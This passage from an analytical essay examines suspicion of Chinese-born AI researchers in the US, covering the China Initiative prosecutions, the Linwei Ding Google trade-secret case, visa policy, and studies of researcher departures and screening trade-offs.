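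Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The next round of the AI dialogue was due the same month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or that the incident channel was working.

In November, Washington could have made a more informative gesture by delaying the remote-access rule for a few months and bringing it into force if Beijing offered nothing in return. Letting Chinese companies keep renting chips in the meantime would have been a moderate sacrifice, of the kind that let wary players identify each other in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. A supporter of the deterrence model would object that a few months of computing power is a lot to give away when the two countries are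 about three months apart in AI.

Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* on 24 November, proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Common requirements would delay each country's own companies, so a government bent on taking the lead would be reluctant to enforce them. Outsiders would know when a model came out and could test it themselves, but they would not know what a laboratory was running in private.

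## Suspicion of Chinese-born AI researchers since the China Initiative

Many of the people who build American AI were born in China, so suspicion of the Chinese government easily becomes suspicion of colleagues. MacroPolo, a US think tank, used papers from a major AI conference in 2022 to identify leading researchers at American institutions, and found that 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The US government may weaken American laboratories and strengthen China's if it distrusts these researchers without good reason, but it may lose the secrets on which the American lead depends if it trusts them too readily.

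### What the China Initiative did

The China Initiative, the US Justice Department's programme against Chinese economic espionage, ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The Department of Justice (2021) listed ten goals, including finding important cases of trade secret theft and warning universities about Chinese influence. Another goal, which made ordinary academic contacts a matter for the FBI, was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and defence companies whom China might persuade to hand over technology.

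The department justified the programme by saying that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade secret cases had some connection to China. FBI Director Christopher Wray said in 2020 that the bureau opened a new counterintelligence case related to China nearly every ten hours, according to the USC US-China Institute. That is almost 880 a year, whereas Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, counts 148 individuals charged in the whole Initiative. Most counterintelligence work never reaches a court, so the difference doesn't show that the other cases were unfounded, but the public cannot tell what they found.

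The lawyer Andrew Kim studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. MIT Technology Review reports his finding that just under half of the defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China, and contrasts this with the official figure of 80%. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the official figure covers only economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government, while Kim also counted ordinary trade secret theft. His period also includes years when such cases seldom involved China. According to *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, people of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants under the act from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards.

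In December 2021 the magazine published a database of 77 Initiative cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. The department had never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so the reporters had to assemble the list themselves. The department removed some cases from its website after the reporters asked about them.

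Neither headline figure proves bias. If most of the theft benefits China, and Chinese agencies prefer to recruit people with ties to China, even unbiased prosecutors would charge many people of Chinese heritage. The low conviction rate partly reflects hackers and intelligence officers who stayed in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Kim's comparison of outcomes is more informative. He found that defendants of Chinese heritage were significantly less likely to be convicted than others, as one would expect if prosecutors had charged them on weaker evidence. A full test would also have to account for defendants who fled.

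Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* extends the record through 2021, to 253 cases and 384 individual defendants. Like Kim, its researchers inferred ethnicity from names, which misses some people of Chinese descent and does not show citizenship.

### Undisclosed funding is not espionage

The law distinguishes cheating an American funding agency from giving China secrets, and a scientist who hides a Chinese salary may be doing only the first.

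| Accusation | What prosecutors have to prove | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Theft of trade secrets, knowing or intending that it would benefit a foreign government | Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer | Convicted in 2021 |
| Trade secret theft | Theft of trade secrets for anyone's benefit | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Convicted in 2026; nearly a year in prison |
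| Grant fraud or false statements | An intent to deceive about something that mattered | Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher in Ohio | Pleaded guilty; 37 months in prison |
| The same | The same | Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist in Tennessee | Acquitted in 2021 |

Hu's case shows how an espionage inquiry could turn into a dispute over paperwork. FBI agents began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of spying and of secretly belonging to Thousand Talents, a Chinese programme that recruits experts from abroad. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) reports that both suspicions were unfounded, but that the agents kept looking until they found a rule that stops NASA from paying for collaboration with China, where Hu had a part-time post at a university in Beijing.

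Anming Hu was the 12th professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the China Initiative and the first to stand trial, according to CSET's *Professor acquittal is China Initiative out of control*. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the FBI watched him for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. Agents also told his employers that he had ties to the Chinese military, according to Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021).

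The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu. He had told his contacts at a NASA laboratory about his work with Chinese institutions, and they and university officials had deleted references to it from his application. The agent in charge admitted he knew little about how research grants work. By the time he was acquitted, Hu, a Canadian citizen, had lost his job because his arrest left him unable to renew his permission to work.

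In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, with omitting Chinese appointments and contracts from a grant application to the Department of Energy. *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (Thomas, 2022) reports that prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after the energy department told them that Chen had not been required to disclose those activities and that disclosing them would not have affected its decision. In the Department of Justice's *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (2022), the prosecutors conceded that they could no longer prove their case. Chen's research group fell apart while the case was pending.

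Other researchers did deceive their funders. Zheng had to pay more than $3.4 million to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and about $413,000 to his university. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his part in Thousand Talents and failing to report the income. Thomas thought Lieber had been careless with his Chinese work and with investigators, but had not set out to exploit American institutions. A government is entitled to know who else pays the scientists it funds, but these convictions are poor evidence of how much China stole.

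Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that real security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases by country had helped create a "harmful perception" that it applied lower standards in cases against people with ties to China. From then on, his division would supervise research cases closely and weigh the evidence of intent before bringing charges. The Heritage Foundation (2022) stressed that his decision followed pressure from left-leaning advocacy groups and unfavourable press coverage. In *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death"*, the law firm Dechert found that the department had dropped the name and some of the more technical cases but was still pursuing espionage and trade secret theft.

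### The case for suspicion

Chinese theft of American technology is well documented. Xu, the intelligence officer in the table, was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, and his targets included aircraft engine technology. A California man went to prison for four years for collecting memory cards from hiding places and carrying them to China's Ministry of State Security. Hackers from the Chinese army broke into the credit agency Equifax, according to an American indictment. The Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes an engineer, Chenguang Gong, who stole designs for technology that detects missile launches.

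Talent programmes are harder to judge. Many countries pay scientists to come home, and joining such a programme was not itself a crime. But some Chinese contracts rewarded recruits for bringing know-how with them, and some recruits kept their American jobs and hid the Chinese ones. A bipartisan Senate report in 2019 called China "the most aggressive" exploiter of American openness, according to the Washington Examiner's *China on campus*.

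China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. An honest Chinese-born researcher could therefore face pressure that an American colleague would not, especially with relatives still in China. Olsen described similar pressure used to make a man return to China. Chinese officials sent his elderly father to the United States with a warning that the family would suffer if the son did not go back. The risk of such pressure justifies precautions around valuable secrets, but the argument is weaker for people who have changed citizenship, as Chen and Hu both had.

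### The theft of Google's AI secrets

The prosecution of Linwei Ding tested the security argument for suspicion of Chinese-born researchers in a case about AI technology. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The material described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still working at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

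At the trial, government experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). On 29 January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI and said Ding had acted "on behalf of China's government".

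On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

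*United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) also notes that timing mattered. Ding applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government in late 2023 and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power. That is the clearest public evidence linking his plans to the state, but he had done most of the copying months earlier.

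Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the restitution at nearly $190,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, Zhisuan, and four entities belonging to the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers major theft of American trade secrets and doesn't require proof that a foreign government was involved.

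Ding's case supports the warning that insiders can carry valuable AI technology to China, but it gives much less support to the claim that Beijing sends them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. An American who sees every such theft as state policy may be overestimating how unified China is, an error Jervis warned about. But a national security official may reasonably care less about his motives than about where Google's designs could have ended up.

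### Restrictions in both countries

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, remained in force after the China Initiative ended, and President Biden kept it. It bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of joining civilian and military technology. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. Consular officers can apply the rule because of where a student earned a degree, regardless of what the student did there. This resembles the change Kot described in export policy, from judging each buyer to restricting a whole category.

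Student policy since 2025 has been inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with party connections or in critical fields. Within weeks Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then in the country. That same month the Department of Homeland Security proposed limiting most foreign students' stays to four years, less time than many American doctorates take. A court ruling put that plan on hold, according to the news service FYI. Trump could hardly have offered to admit 600,000 during trade talks if officials had thought that Chinese students in general were a grave danger.

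Some members of Congress want to revive the Initiative. The House voted 237 to 180 in September 2024 to create a similar programme called the "CCP Initiative", but the Senate did not pass the bill. House appropriators tried again in 2025 with instructions attached to the Justice Department's budget.

AI companies have their own reasons to screen staff. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting over concerns about Chinese spying. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, so a chip design company may need a licence before a Chinese citizen can join a project. Companies seldom publish their vetting rules, so outsiders cannot tell how many people they turn away or whether Chinese applicants fare worse than equally qualified applicants from elsewhere.

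The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's anti-Chinese statements accounted for about 40% of his decision. Anthropic had just described China as an adversarial nation while tightening its rules on Chinese-owned customers. Yao stayed in the American industry, so his move did not help China.

China has restricted its own AI experts too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Many Chinese believed this had happened to Meng Wanzhou of Huawei in Canada. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Each government therefore suspects that the other will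 exploit people who cross the border, and both can cite real cases.

### What researchers have measured

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

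The survey took place just as the Initiative was collapsing amid heavy publicity, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. It also measured thoughts of leaving rather than actual departures. Xie and colleagues therefore tracked scientists' moves using the addresses on their publications. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75% after the Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and rising Chinese research budgets could explain part of the increase.

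*The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger design. It compares American life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. From 2018 the NIH investigated hundreds of scientists over foreign ties, and by the end of 2021 nearly 100 had resigned or lost their jobs. After the investigations began, the China group's output fell relative to the other group's, especially when the study counted citations as well as papers. The decline was steepest in fields that relied heavily on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators.

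This comparison controls for anything that affected all international research equally, but not fully for the pandemic, because China closed its borders for longer than most countries. It also measures ties to China rather than ancestry, so it doesn't show how much worse the effect was for scientists born there.

Physicists reported similar caution. In an American Physical Society survey that Thomas describes, nearly 20% of respondents had withdrawn from international collaborations because of research security policies. More than three-quarters of those had chosen to withdraw. Some had stopped writing recommendation letters for students who wanted jobs in China.

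None of these studies is about AI. Biologists depend on federal grants and must follow the disclosure rules that come with them, whereas many leading AI researchers work for companies, earn far more and can change employers within a week. A fall in biomedical output therefore shows that suspicion can harm research, but it does not show how much suspicion has harmed American AI.

The direct evidence on AI researchers is more reassuring. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still in the United States, so at most 13 could have gone to China over a period that included most of the Initiative, the pandemic and DeepSeek's rise. However, the study covers people who already had good American jobs, and younger researchers may be easier to deter. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell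 from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, although the pandemic and improvements in Chinese universities also contributed.

In 2025 the Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year. Americans who want to exclude Chinese students sometimes cite researchers who trained in the United States and then left. The Hoover figures suggest that DeepSeek would still have had most of its staff without them. For the same reason, American suspicion cannot be the main cause of DeepSeek's success.

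### Talent as a channel of the spiral

In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected him of communism. Their fear of a Chinese threat helped to create one, because they kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

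The same could happen in AI. Washington could respond to a case like Ding's by tightening its rules for everyone of similar origin. Some honest researchers would leave, and a few would take senior jobs in Chinese laboratories, so the United States would lose expertise that China gained. As China's models improved, American officials would become more alarmed and make the next set of rules stricter. The Carnegie figures suggest that this loop was weak among established AI researchers up to 2025. It could become stronger as Chinese laboratories offer better work, because researchers who feel unwelcome in the United States will have a good alternative.

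Suspicion can also feed a spiral by cutting the contacts that correct mistakes. Outsiders learned much of what they know about Chinese laboratories from published papers, conferences and conversations. Graylin, for example, formed his view of their attitude to superintelligence on a visit to Shanghai. A Chinese-born researcher in California may have former classmates at DeepSeek and be able to tell an American official whether a boast is serious, but is less likely to volunteer this if such ties invite an investigation. China's travel limits also reduce these contacts. But a friend at a Chinese laboratory may repeat what the party wants Americans to believe, and some contacts may be collecting information themselves.

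### Race and the reading of threats

Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives the "yellow peril" image of Asia as technically gifted and menacing. She says that presenting the rivalry as a clash of civilisations makes Chinese technology seem dangerous because of who built it. Official remarks give her some support. FBI director Christopher Wray told the Senate in 2018 that China was a "whole-of-society threat", and in 2019 Kiron Skinner, then the State Department's director of policy planning, said that China was the United States' first great power competitor that was "not Caucasian".

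If McInerney is right, better intelligence about the Chinese government would not remove all of the suspicion, because some of it does not stem from that government's actions. The alarm over Japanese computing in the 1980s fits her argument because Japan was an ally, though Japan's commercial success explains much of that alarm.

Defenders of the security case could reply that Americans feared the Soviet Union at least as much, and that Xinjiang, Taiwan and the theft cases would worry them whatever race the Chinese were. Olsen insisted that the department was concerned with the Chinese government and its agents, not with people of Chinese descent. Racial bias is easier to test for in jury selection and prosecutions than in rhetoric. Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected the claim in June 2026 (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). Kim's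 conviction rates, however, point toward bias. The racial and security explanations can both be partly true, because people can attach their prejudice to a real threat.

### The price of missing a spy

Excessive trust can also do great harm. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had passed British vetting, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb and probably shortened its bomb project by a year or two. A rival that stole an AI model might avoid almost the whole cost of training one.

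When few researchers are stealing secrets, even a screening programme with a low error rate can flag mostly honest people. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 Chinese-born researchers are thieves, and that a programme flags 80% of thieves and 2% of everyone else. It would flag 8 thieves and about 200 honest researchers, so only about 4% of those flagged would be guilty. An employer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 25 honest researchers for every thief.

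That could still be worthwhile if one theft would give a rival a system that changed the balance of power, but not if the thief would probably take designs the rival could soon work out for itself. The employer can also keep most of the 200 if it looks more closely at the people it flags before acting, as Olsen told prosecutors to do with evidence of intent.

Screening by nationality also misses American-born spies such as Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviets bomb secrets independently of Fuchs, and it can't prevent distillation, which doesn't require an employee. Limits on who can copy sensitive files would apply to every employee, without anyone having to guess who is loyal. Ding uploaded documents for nearly a year, so a system that detected large transfers to personal accounts might have stopped him early.
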